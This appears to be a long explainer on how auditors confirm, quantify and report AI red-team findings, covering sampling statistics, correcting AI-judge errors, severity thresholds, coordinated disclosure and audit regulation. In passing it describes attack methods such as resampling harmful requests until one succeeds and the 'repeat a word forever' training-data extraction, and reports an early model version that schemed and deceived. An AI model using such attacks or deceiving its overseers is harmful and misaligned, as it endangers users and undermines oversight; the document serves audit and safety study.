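Suppose a red-teamer tells a chatbot that she has missed a dose of her blood thinner, and it advises her to take a double dose next time, which could cause dangerous bleeding. The conversation shows that the chatbot gave this advice once. Before reporting it as a finding, the auditors need to know whether the chatbot repeats the advice, whether something in the test caused it, how often users would get the same answer and how badly it could hurt them.

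### Repeating the question and changing the wording

The simplest check is to ask the same question again in a new conversation, since language models vary their answers partly at random. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five fairly small open models. When they took one answer per request with the randomness switched off, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. Qwen2.5-7B also started at 1.6% but reached only 63.9%, a difference between the two models that taking one answer per request had missed.

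The auditors shouldn't dismiss the double-dose advice just because the chatbot answers correctly the next ten times. A chatbot that gives the bad advice on 10% of attempts will produce ten good answers in a row about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰).

Wording can matter even more than repetition. Angell and colleagues had another AI model rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the models under test. They estimated that Llama-3.1-8B would give a harmful answer about once in 8 million attempts when asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. The estimate rose to 28% for the worst of the 25 versions, which asked for "the leading method to encourage xenophobic stances". An ordinary user could easily have typed that version.

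The auditors could rephrase the question about the blood thinner, misspell words, name other drugs and ask in other languages. Few users will see the bad advice if only one odd sentence triggers it. If it appears with many drugs, the auditors have found a larger problem than the one they started with.

### Checking the test itself

A failure can come from the test instead of the system. If a chatbot endorses a double dose of a medicine, an auditing agent might have told it earlier in the conversation that a doctor had recommended that dose. The auditors might also have raised the setting that controls randomness far above its normal level, or marked the answer against outdated medical advice. They can check by restoring normal conditions one at a time and seeing whether the failure persists.

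A request that an audit treats as harmful may be harmless. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 prompts that an earlier study had written to break AI companies' rules. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten prompts about political activities. The earlier study had reported its highest success rate, over 80%, in this category for two of OpenAI's models, and presented that as a weakness in the models. In another study, the software that judged the answers flagged some that contained only a marker for the end of the text. A person who read a few of the flagged answers would have noticed both problems.

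### How many clean trials are enough

If a failure occurs on a share *p* of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* attempts is:

**chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

A small number of random checks will usually find a common failure. If 25% of the pieces of work would fail, 17 random checks have a 99% chance of catching at least one, because 1 − 0.75¹⁷ is about 0.99. Bodkin and colleagues used this calculation to plan their checks on whether AI researchers understand their own code.

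Rare failures take far more trials to detect. The table shows how many trials auditors need for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, and how many failures would occur each day in a system with a million daily uses.

| Failure rate | Trials for a 95% chance of seeing it | Failures a day at a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 4 | 11 | 250,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 1,000 |
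| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 10 |

If the chatbot recommends a double dose once in every 10,000 uses, about 100 people a day will get that advice. An audit of 1,000 conversations would have only about a 10% chance of finding it.

The same formula shows what auditors can conclude when they find nothing. They look for the failure rate that would produce *n* clean trials only 5% of the time, so that (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For small rates, the solution is close to a simple rule:

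**95% upper bound on the failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ n**

AdvBench is a widely used set of 520 harmful prompts. If a model answers all of them safely, its failure rate on similar prompts could still be as high as 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) recommends that developers publish this bound instead of only reporting that they saw no harmful answers.

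A benchmark that finds no failures can still be adequate for a common harm, but nearly useless for a rare one. Kaur asks how far 520 safe answers should shift someone's belief between two possible failure rates, one twice the other. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, the clean result is about 14 times as likely under the lower rate, which is fairly strong evidence. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, it is only 1.3 times as likely.

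All these calculations assume independent trials. Many benchmarks contain groups of similar prompts, and a model that refuses one will probably refuse the others. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where *m* is the size of each group and *ρ* measures how similar results are within a group. With groups of 25 and a *ρ* of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 520 prompts are then equivalent to about 153 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 0.57% to roughly 2%.

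Kaur also warns against counting every message in a red-team attack as a separate trial. An expert who sends 100 messages, each based on the last reply, has completed one trial. A second trial requires starting again with a different person or a fresh set-up.

Auditors also have to say what they are counting. In a report on its model Claude 2, Anthropic said that four of 328 prompts had led to an answer worse than a standard refusal. It had sampled five answers to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but didn't say how many of those answers were bad. About 1.2% of prompts led to a bad answer, but the share of all answers that were bad, which matters more to users, could have been from about 0.2% to 1.2%.

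Running the same test on models with planted flaws helps auditors judge how strongly a clean result suggests that a model is safe. In Kaur's hypothetical example, a red-team exercise provokes failures in 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If the exercise finds nothing, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine (0.9 ÷ 0.1). If it provoked failures in 85% of safe models too, the odds would fall by a factor of only 1.5 (0.15 ÷ 0.10). Most developers who build models with planted flaws don't report how often their tests catch them.

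### Failures too rare to sample

Some harms are unacceptable even at a rate of 1 in 100,000. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes ordinary sampling as computationally infeasible for measuring rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Researchers have developed two alternatives, but both rely on assumptions that auditors need to check.

Angell and colleagues estimated how often a model gives rare harmful answers by altering its internal activity to make those answers more common, sampling from the altered version, and correcting for the change. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to produce a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as one-thousandth of a failure. This method, called importance sampling, let them estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. Their estimates generally agreed with those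 from 10,000 ordinary samples. The method requires white-box access, and they tested it only on single questions, not long conversations.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use a small test to predict how likely the riskiest question in a much larger set is to produce a harmful behaviour. They estimate this probability for each test question, fit a line to the ten riskiest, and extend it to the larger set. When they used 900 questions about dangerous substances to make predictions for a set of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all their tests of this kind, the forecasts were too low 34% of the time. The method also assumes that users will ask the same sort of questions as the auditors, so it can't predict a failure caused by a new kind of use.

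### False alarms when auditors run many tests

An auditor who tests enough scenarios will almost certainly find "risks" that don't exist. At the usual 5% significance level, a test of a harmless scenario gives a false alarm 5% of the time, so an auditor who tests 200 harmless scenarios should expect about ten false alarms.

One remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of tests. With 200 scenarios, a result then counts only if chance would produce it less than 0.025% of the time. This nearly always prevents false alarms, but the auditors will also miss many real problems, which is a serious drawback in an audit meant to uncover risks.

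Another remedy is to use the first round only to decide what to test again. Suppose the auditors also test 20 harmful scenarios, and each test has an 80% chance of detecting a real problem. The first round flags about 16 real problems and ten false ones. If the auditors repeat those 26 tests with new data, they will confirm about 13 real problems and, on average, half a false one.

They will also have missed about seven of the 20 real problems, including three that the second test failed to confirm. For severe harms, it therefore seems better to call an unconfirmed result "unresolved" and keep testing than to dismiss it. The report should also give the total number of scenarios tested, because readers will judge three positive results out of five very differently from three out of 200.

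### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

When an AI judge sorts thousands of conversations, its sensitivity is the share of harmful conversations it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless ones it doesn't flag. If harm is rare, most of the conversations it flags can be harmless even when both figures are high.

Consider 10,000 conversations, of which 1% are harmful. The judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%.

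| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 288 flags, about 31%, are correct. An auditor who reported the flagged share, 2.88%, would make the harm seem almost three times as common as it is.

Auditors can correct the rate with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical tests:

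**true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)**

Here it gives (0.0288 + 0.98 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.0088 ÷ 0.88, or 1%, which is correct.

The correction works only if the auditors know the judge's error rates accurately. If they put its specificity at 97% instead of 98%, the formula gives a rate below zero. To estimate the error rates, people have to label some of the same conversations. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to include the uncertainty from this step. In this example, even if people labelled 1,000 harmless conversations, the uncertainty by their method would be about one percentage point either way, as large as the rate itself. For a rare harm, it is simpler to have people read all 288 flagged conversations, then a random sample of the rest to see what the judge missed.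 *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction becomes unstable when a judge is little better than chance, because the formula's denominator is then close to zero.

The share of an AI judge's flags that are right may differ from one set of answers to another. *SARSteer* (2025) compared an AI judge's verdicts with people's on 500 answers from models that process audio. People considered 186 unsafe. The judge missed only three of these but also flagged 43 of the 314 safe ones, so about 81% of its flags were right. If it made errors at the same rates in a collection where only 1% of the answers were unsafe, about 7% of its flags would be right.

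The error rates can also change. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four AI judges against 6,642 human labels on answers that models had given under attack. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance. The sample included only answers that another judge had labeled harmful, so it contained many confusing cases, and the result probably understates how well judges do on ordinary answers. But red teams also produce confusing cases. Some attacks tried thousands of variations until a judge labeled one harmful, and many of these apparent successes were the judge's mistakes.

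AI judges are also less reliable on some subjects than others. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found them generally poor at recognising unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better with explicit content such as violence. This is worrying for the blood thinner example, since the dangerous answer may sound calm and helpful. If a judge misses most failures of this kind, a low count is little reassurance. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges that monitor customer service agents, concludes that a failure rate near zero from such a judge is no evidence about the true rate.

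### Choosing what to sample

A failure rate also depends on where the conversations or posts came from. Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues (2025), in *Doing Audits Right?*, examined how platforms and their auditors choose samples under the European Union's Digital Services Act. They describe several methods:

- In simple random sampling, every post has the same chance of selection. This suits an estimate of how common a problem is across the whole platform.
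- In stratified sampling, auditors divide the posts into groups, such as languages, and sample each group separately.
- In sampling proportional to size, a measure of size determines each item's chance of selection. For example, auditors could make a video with a million views more likely to enter the sample than one with ten.

Stratified sampling helps when a risk may be concentrated in a small group. If 2% of a platform's posts are in Latvian, a random sample of 1,000 will include only about 20 of them. Auditors could instead sample 300 Latvian posts and 700 others. If 10% of the sampled Latvian posts and 1% of the others contain illegal threats, the auditors can weight the results to estimate the overall rate: 0.02 × 10% + 0.98 × 1% = 1.18%. Reporting only the overall rate would hide a serious problem for Latvian speakers.

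To tell whether a low rate of illegal posts is due to good moderation or to users rarely posting illegal content, an auditor needs samples from both before and after the platform removes posts. The earlier sample shows what people try to post, and the later one shows what users are likely to see. Outside researchers can usually collect only posts that remain online.

Auditors need enough context to judge each item. Sekwenz and colleagues give the example of the reply "yes, let's do that", which looks harmless until someone reads the antisemitic post above it. They recommend that at least two people classify every item and that a team of experts settle disagreements.

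They then compared 19 reports from the first round of risk assessments and audits under the Act. Snapchat was the clearest about its methods, with daily random samples and a stated margin of error. They could not tell how the company had sampled for ten of the 15 platforms or groups of platforms whose risk assessments they compared. The accounting firm EY, one of the auditors, typically checked 25 items when there were more than 250 to choose from, and at least 15 more if it found an exception.

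Checking 25 items can be enough to see whether a routine procedure usually works, but it is a weak way to look for harm. If 5% of cases go wrong, a random sample of 25 will contain no failures 28% of the time (0.95²⁵). Even after 25 clean items, the true failure rate could be as high as 11%. The Act's rules require auditors to limit "detection risk", the risk of missing something relevant to their conclusion, and to justify their sample sizes. A calculation like this one would help readers see whether auditors had met those requirements.

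Testing a chatbot with more questions doesn't help if they are unlike the ones real users ask. Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real users' messages and found the prompts far more similar to each other than to the messages. Auditors therefore can't infer from a perfect score on such prompts that a chatbot will rarely fail in ordinary conversations. The prompts may resemble the messages of people who deliberately attack chatbots, but Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

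### Comparing success rates from different exercises

Chouldechova and colleagues criticise comparisons of unlike things, including one between two methods of attacking Llama 2. The researchers who developed the newer method reported that it succeeded for 89% of harmful requests, while the older method succeeded for 31%. But they took 392 answers to each request with their own method and picked the most promising one, and took only one answer with the older method. A request that works only 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 attempts.

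Chouldechova's team also tried repeating harmful requests without using any attack method. After 50 attempts at each, 83% of the requests had succeeded against a version of Llama 2. In another study that also allowed about 50 attempts, the best of 17 attack methods had scored 88%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but much of the attacks' success may have come from repeated attempts.

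A judge can distort a comparison between two systems even if everything else is the same. Suppose two systems each give a harmful answer to half of all attacks, and the judge is right 80% of the time about both. For system A, it flags 76% of the harmful answers and 16% of the safe ones, so the measured attack success rate is 46%. For system B, it flags 90% of the harmful answers and 30% of the safe ones, so the measured rate is 60%. System A looks clearly safer only because the judge makes different mistakes on the two systems.

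Success rates from separate exercises are therefore rarely comparable as published. To find out which of two systems is safer, auditors should run the same attacks on both, with the same number of attempts and the same definition of harm, and have people check a sample of the judge's decisions for each system. They also need enough prompts. By Kaur's calculation, auditors need about 3,700 prompts for each system to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, they would detect it only 23% of the time.

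### Severity thresholds and who should set them

How serious a finding is depends on the harm a failure could cause as well as the confirmed failure rate. A chatbot that gives the wrong opening hours once in 1,000 uses may be acceptable, but one that recommends a double dose of blood thinner that often is not. A severity threshold, set in advance, is the level of harm, or the chance of it, that requires action. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) explains that in standard risk management, an organisation sets these criteria while planning, before it analyses any risk.

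The leading AI companies set their own thresholds, which differ. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compared the companies' policies on cyberattacks in July. OpenAI's threshold depends on what a model can do, such as automating an attack on a reasonably well-defended target. Google DeepMind's depends on how much extra harm is likely to result. Anthropic's policy of February 2026 had no threshold for cyberattacks. The same model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's. Companies often use private tests to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, so outsiders can't easily check.

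Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum based on expected harm, which any company could make stricter:

**expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success**

The harm that AI adds is the harm expected with it minus the harm expected without it. For example, suppose criminals attempt one kind of attack 1,000 times a year, succeed 2% of the time and cause $1 million of damage with each success. The expected harm is $20 million a year. If an AI model raises the number of attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 3%, the expected harm rises to $45 million, so the model adds $25 million. The inputs to this calculation are mostly guesses. Anterola and colleagues describe their own figures for cyberattacks as illustrative, and found too little evidence to set a number for biological weapons.

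As a reference point for severity, laws in California and New York require developers to address risks of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. However, a threshold for catastrophes can miss harm that builds up slowly. Suppose the chatbot recommends a double dose to 100 people a day, 2% of them follow the advice, and a tenth of those need hospital treatment. That is 0.2 people a day, or about 73 a year, which is more than 50, but California's law concerns harm from a single incident.

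An average can also hide serious harm to a small group. The European Union's rules for audits under the Digital Services Act require auditors to consider the likelihood and severity of a risk for the groups it affects most. A double dose may do little harm to most people but kill someone who already has a bleeding ulcer, so the threshold should protect that person.

If a company sets the threshold after seeing the results, it can choose one that its product passes. The company bears most of the losses from a delay, while other people bear most of the harm from a dangerous release. Kaur shows how much this matters using a regulator who considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay and begins with no view on whether the system is safe. That regulator should demand evidence strong enough to shift the odds by a factor of 100. Distinguishing an acceptable failure rate of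 0.5% from one of 1% would then take 915 trials without a failure, and distinguishing 1 in 20,000 from 1 in 10,000 would take about 92,000. A company that considered the two outcomes equally bad could release the system without any trials.

Regulators seem best placed to set the minimum, after consulting the people at risk, but they have left much of this to the companies. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) notes that nobody has published an authoritative set of thresholds, although governments made this a goal at a summit in Seoul in 2024. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 0% for consulting the public or regulators about how much risk is acceptable. Until regulators set minimums, auditors can agree on thresholds with doctors, patients or other relevant people and write them down before testing. Brundage and colleagues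 also want auditors to be free to set their own measures and criteria rather than accept the company's.

Auditors can't set a threshold for a risk nobody has thought of, but once a red-teamer discovers it, they can still decide what rate would be unacceptable before they measure how often it happens. The red-teamer's first conversation shows only that the chatbot can give dangerous advice. For the worst harms, auditors may not need a rate. If a chatbot gives instructions for making a nerve agent and an expert confirms that they work, one answer is enough to require action.

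## Reporting a risk and getting it fixed

Auditors who confirm that a chatbot tells people to take a double dose of blood thinner still have to get the chatbot changed. They need to give the developer enough detail to act on, and someone needs the power to hold back the product if the developer does nothing.

### What a usable report contains

The developer's engineers will use the report to reproduce and fix the fault. Hospitals and regulators will use it to decide how much to trust the chatbot. The table shows an invented report that would help with both tasks.

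| Part of the report | Entry for the blood thinner finding |
|---|---|
| Scope | The public chatbot, as it was on 3 November, answering patients' questions about missed doses of four blood thinners |
| Access | Black-box only; no view of the safety filters or the developer's instructions to the model |
| Method | 1,000 new conversations in English, each worded differently; two pharmacists judged every answer |
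| Evidence | 30 answers recommended a double dose; full conversations attached |
| Uncertainty | Failure rate of 3%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 4%; real patients may word their questions differently |
| Not tested | Other languages, other medicines, voice conversations, long conversations |
| Recommended fix | The chatbot should tell patients not to double a dose and to ask a pharmacist; retest with new wordings |

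The "not tested" entry is easy to leave out, but it shows a pharmacy that wants to offer the chatbot in Spanish that the audit provides no evidence about its customers. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that customers may otherwise mistake limited findings for an endorsement of the whole system. Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI audits, so she has a business interest in the rules about who may do them, but her advice on reports is sensible. She wants readers to know who did the work, what expertise they had, which safeguards they examined and what they left out, and she wants auditors to disclose their commercial ties to the company.

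*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) includes recommended improvements in its audit report template. But auditors with black-box access usually don't know what caused a fault, so it may be better for them to specify the result they want, such as fewer than one double-dose answer in 1,000, and let the engineers decide how to achieve it. This also protects the auditors' independence. Desai points out that a firm that helped design a company's safeguards may not be objective about them, and an auditor who designs a repair and then tests it has the same problem.

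### From disclosure to a decision

Security researchers often report a flaw to the company privately, give it a fixed time to make repairs, and then publish, a practice called coordinated disclosure. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues did this before publishing *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023). They had found that when asked to repeat a word such as "poem" forever, ChatGPT eventually began to output passages from its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI in August 2023 and published 90 days later. They also warned that blocking this one request would not remove the memorised data from the model.

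Companies can act quickly when the fault is in ordinary software. In 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which can use a computer on someone's behalf. When the center's testers combined the flaws with a trick on the AI model itself, they could take over a user's session in about half of their attempts. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

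Outsiders who find other kinds of harm often have no obvious place to report it. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes people who post flaws on social media, tell only one of several affected companies, or keep quiet because they fear a lawsuit or a ban. The paper proposes a standard report that gives the system and version, the flaw, how to reproduce it, how serious it seems, and whom it could affect. Companies would accept reports about more than security, and would promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow agreed rules. A coordination centre would pass each report to every affected company. If the dangerous advice about blood thinners comes from the underlying language model, for example, a dozen pharmacy apps built on that model may have the same fault. The proposals adapt practices that already work in software security,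 but the paper doesn't test them on AI.

Patients could protect themselves from the double-dose advice if they knew about it, so the 90-day wait before publishing the problem, which may suit a security flaw, could be too long here. The auditors might ask the developer to block answers about missed doses within a day, and warn the public soon afterwards, while the engineers work on a lasting fix.

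The auditors should test the repair with new wordings, because the developer may have blocked only the ones in the report. Suppose they hold another 1,000 conversations and the chatbot never advises a double dose. The failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, by the rule of 3 ÷ *n*. If patients ask 10,000 such questions a day, up to 30 answers could give that advice. The auditors should also check that the chatbot hasn't started refusing harmless questions about medicines, since people who get no answer may guess.

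Somebody then has to decide whether to release the chatbot, delay it or withdraw it. The product's managers have the most to lose from a delay, so they shouldn't decide alone. They may also dispute the finding or press the auditors to narrow it. Desai considers this the real test of an auditor's independence. A fair report can print the company's objections beside the evidence without softening the finding.

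### Evidence that audits change systems

The best-known evidence comes from an audit of face-analysis software. In 2017 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial services that classify a person's gender from a photograph, using pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. All three services made mistakes far more often on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. The researchers sent their results to Microsoft, IBM and Face++, the companies behind the services, and published them in February 2018 with the companies named.

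Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini repeated the Gender Shades test in August 2018 for *Actionable Auditing* (2019). They added Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named.

| Company | Named in the first audit? | Error rate for darker-skinned women, 2017 | Same group, 2018 | Everyone, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
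| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |

All three named companies had released new versions, and all three did better than Amazon and Kairos, which had not been named. This suggests that public naming helped, but nobody tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may also have improved from a worse starting point. The named companies also knew what kind of photographs the auditors used, and could have concentrated on those. IBM's result shows why someone other than the developer should do the retest. IBM had reported an error rate of about 3.5% for darker-skinned women on photographs it had chosen itself, but the auditors measured 17%.

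After improving the accuracy of its feature that guessed people's gender, Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would retire the feature.

These services were already on sale. Evidence that a finding changed a product before release comes mostly from single cases. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, reported that Apollo Research had tested an early version and advised against releasing it, even internally, because it schemed and deceived so often. Anthropic released a later version instead. But it had already found for itself that the early version obeyed harmful instructions too readily, so it might have made the change without Apollo's advice.

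Companies can also fail to act on a warning. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI ignored its staff's concerns about the security of its models months before the breach at Hugging Face. Cases like this are less likely to become public than successful repairs, so the published record probably makes audits look more effective than they are.

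### Passing an audit without meeting its purpose

An audit can also satisfy every rule without changing anything. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in American forensic laboratories, which use probabilistic genotyping software to analyse DNA from crime scenes, especially mixtures from several people. An analyst enters the data and an estimate of how many people contributed to the sample. The software then calculates a likelihood ratio, which compares how well the DNA fits two explanations, one in which the suspect contributed and one in which the suspect didn't. The makers of STRmix, a leading program, say laboratories have used it in more than 690,000 cases worldwide.

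Each laboratory has to test the software before using it in real cases, and ASB 018, a standard published in 2020, sets out how. Its purpose is to have laboratories work out which kinds of sample the software can handle, so that nobody relies on it for the others. In at least two federal cases, judges excluded results because the samples fell outside the range that the laboratory had tested.

Jin and colleagues studied five test reports on STRmix, more than 280 pages in all, from four laboratories. They concluded that all five could count as compliant, yet none used the errors it had found to set limits on the software's use. In two of the reports, the testers gave the software the true number of contributors, which analysts have to estimate in real cases. In another report, users underestimated the number in 25 of 40 five-person samples, and in several of these the software's results wrongly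 favored excluding someone who had contributed. The laboratory claimed that a trained analyst would notice such errors, but did not test this.

The researchers blame the standard's wording. It requires laboratories to "address" or "consider" a question without specifying a minimum amount of testing, and it leaves important terms undefined. It also covers the software and its user separately, so a laboratory can comply without ever testing them together.

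The study has limits. The researchers gave each requirement its most permissive reading, and a stricter inspector might have failed some of the reports. Three of the reports are older than the standard, and only one claims to follow it. Two of the researchers often testify as expert witnesses in cases involving this software. But laboratories can choose the permissive reading too. The standard was meant to keep unreliable results out of court, but in one case a judge counted compliance with it as a reason to admit the evidence.

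New York City's hiring-audit law has similar weaknesses. Employers must publish a summary of the audit, including the selection-rate ratios, but they don't have to stop using the tool, however bad the results are. The law covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. The study couldn't determine which of the others were breaking the law and which had decided that it didn't apply to them.

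New York City has done little to check whether companies comply with the law. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that the city agency responsible had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) concludes that the law's scope seems too narrow to have meaningfully changed employers' behaviour.

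### How the Digital Services Act divides the work

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires separate risk assessments and compliance audits. A platform or search engine with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks of its own service every year and before it launches a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. It must then reduce the risks it finds. It must also pay for a compliance audit every year. If the auditor's opinion is less than fully positive, the platform has a month to report what it will do about the recommendations or justify doing something else. Since October 2025, approved researchers have been able to request unpublished data.

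The duty to assess risks before a launch has already led one company to withdraw a feature. In April 2024 TikTok introduced an app in France and Spain that let users earn points by watching videos and exchange the points for rewards such as gift cards. The European Commission opened a case because TikTok had not submitted a risk assessment first, and raised concerns about addiction, especially among children. TikTok suspended the rewards within days and promised in August not to bring them back to the EU, without the Commission having to prove that the app had made anyone addicted.

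Paid audits seem less likely to uncover a risk if auditors concentrate on procedure, as Meßmer and Degeling predicted. Outside researchers are freer to look for risks that a platform has overlooked, but they depend on it for data. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

### The White House accord

The United States has no comparable federal law for AI models. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page accord instead. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces much of the wording. Each company promises four layers of "controls and audits":

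- **Controls:** The company monitors what its models can do and how they behave during training and use, especially in relation to cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats. It also ensures that they don't hack into other systems.
- **Internal team:** Staff check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- **External assessment:** An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls work as intended.
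- **Board committee:** An independent committee of directors receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The accord creates no new legal requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves. The signatories left room for a law, accepting that "it may make sense to codify these steps" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

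The companies have since agreed to some dates, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). They are to form the internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, they are to set minimum internal standards for their technical controls, and they aim to have the board committee meet by then too. The auditors have no deadline to finish. The companies may hire them a month before settling the standards they are to check.

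Desai's main objection is that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to do an assessment, what counts as independence or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality.

The external assessment also has a narrow purpose: to check whether the company's controls work as the company intended. This makes it closer to a compliance audit than to an audit that uncovers risks. For example, an auditor could confirm that a filter reliably blocks questions about nerve agents without checking what the model tells people about their medicines.

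### Who should assess AI companies, and by what standards

Several states have gone further than the federal government. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, lets leading developers design their own safety practices but requires them to publish the details. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the law as a way to gather evidence for later rules and notes that it has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. California still needs more and better assessors. MLex's *California lawmakers proposing third-party assessments of AI systems* (2026) reported that two state legislators said in June they would align their bills on standards for independent assessments.

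People disagree about who should assess AI models. Some proposals rely on private organisations that would certify models against set requirements. Others would create a single body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that supervises American stockbrokers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* supports building such a body but warns that industry funding could create conflicts of interest. It also asks whether the body would have guaranteed access to the most advanced models or depend on each company's goodwill.

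Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release, along with assessments by qualified outsiders. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), which represents leading developers, describes outside assessments as something companies can use "where appropriate". The difference is important because a company that decides when an assessment is appropriate can choose not to have one. Nearly everyone in this debate has a stake in it. Microsoft sells AI, the Forum's members would have to submit to the assessments, and firms such as Schellman would be paid to carry them out.

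One argument for mandatory audits is that a developer volunteering for a demanding audit may have to delay its product while less careful rivals release theirs. A law would impose the same delay on all developers and could also give auditors access that companies would otherwise refuse. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) adds that outside assessors can reduce conflicts of interest and bring a wider range of expertise.

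Lawmakers may require audits before anyone knows how to do them well. The same organisation acknowledges that tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know are still notoriously difficult to build. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) calls the existing market for AI assurance fragmented and largely ad hoc. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticises OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework because its requirements, including third-party audits, depend on prerequisites that the blueprint doesn't state. A weak audit can be worse than none if it persuades a hospital to stop asking questions. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, whom Duball quotes, wants strong legal liability and regulation instead of voluntary promises.

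If passing an audit protected a company from lawsuits, the company would have a reason to choose the most lenient auditor. A law could avoid this by requiring audits without treating a favourable result as proof of safety or as a defence in court. It could also require companies to publish what the auditors left untested and to answer each finding in writing. The genotyping study suggests that such a law would need to be specific. A duty to "consider" the auditors' findings would leave developers free to release the product without acting on them.

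## Making findings hold up when an audit is repeated

Suppose an audit finds that TikTok shows distressed young people too many self-harm videos, and a second audit a year later finds far fewer. TikTok may have improved its feed, people may have posted fewer such videos, the second team may have counted them differently, or the difference may be due to chance. In two recent studies, researchers repeated earlier audits and tried to work out why the results changed.

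### Repeating two audits of TikTok

In early 2025, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues repeated two sock-puppet audits of TikTok's "For You" feed (*Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, 2025). Maximilian Boeker and Aleksandra Urman published the first in 2022, and Karan Vombatkere and colleagues the second in 2024. Both teams had studied which user actions most affect what TikTok recommends.

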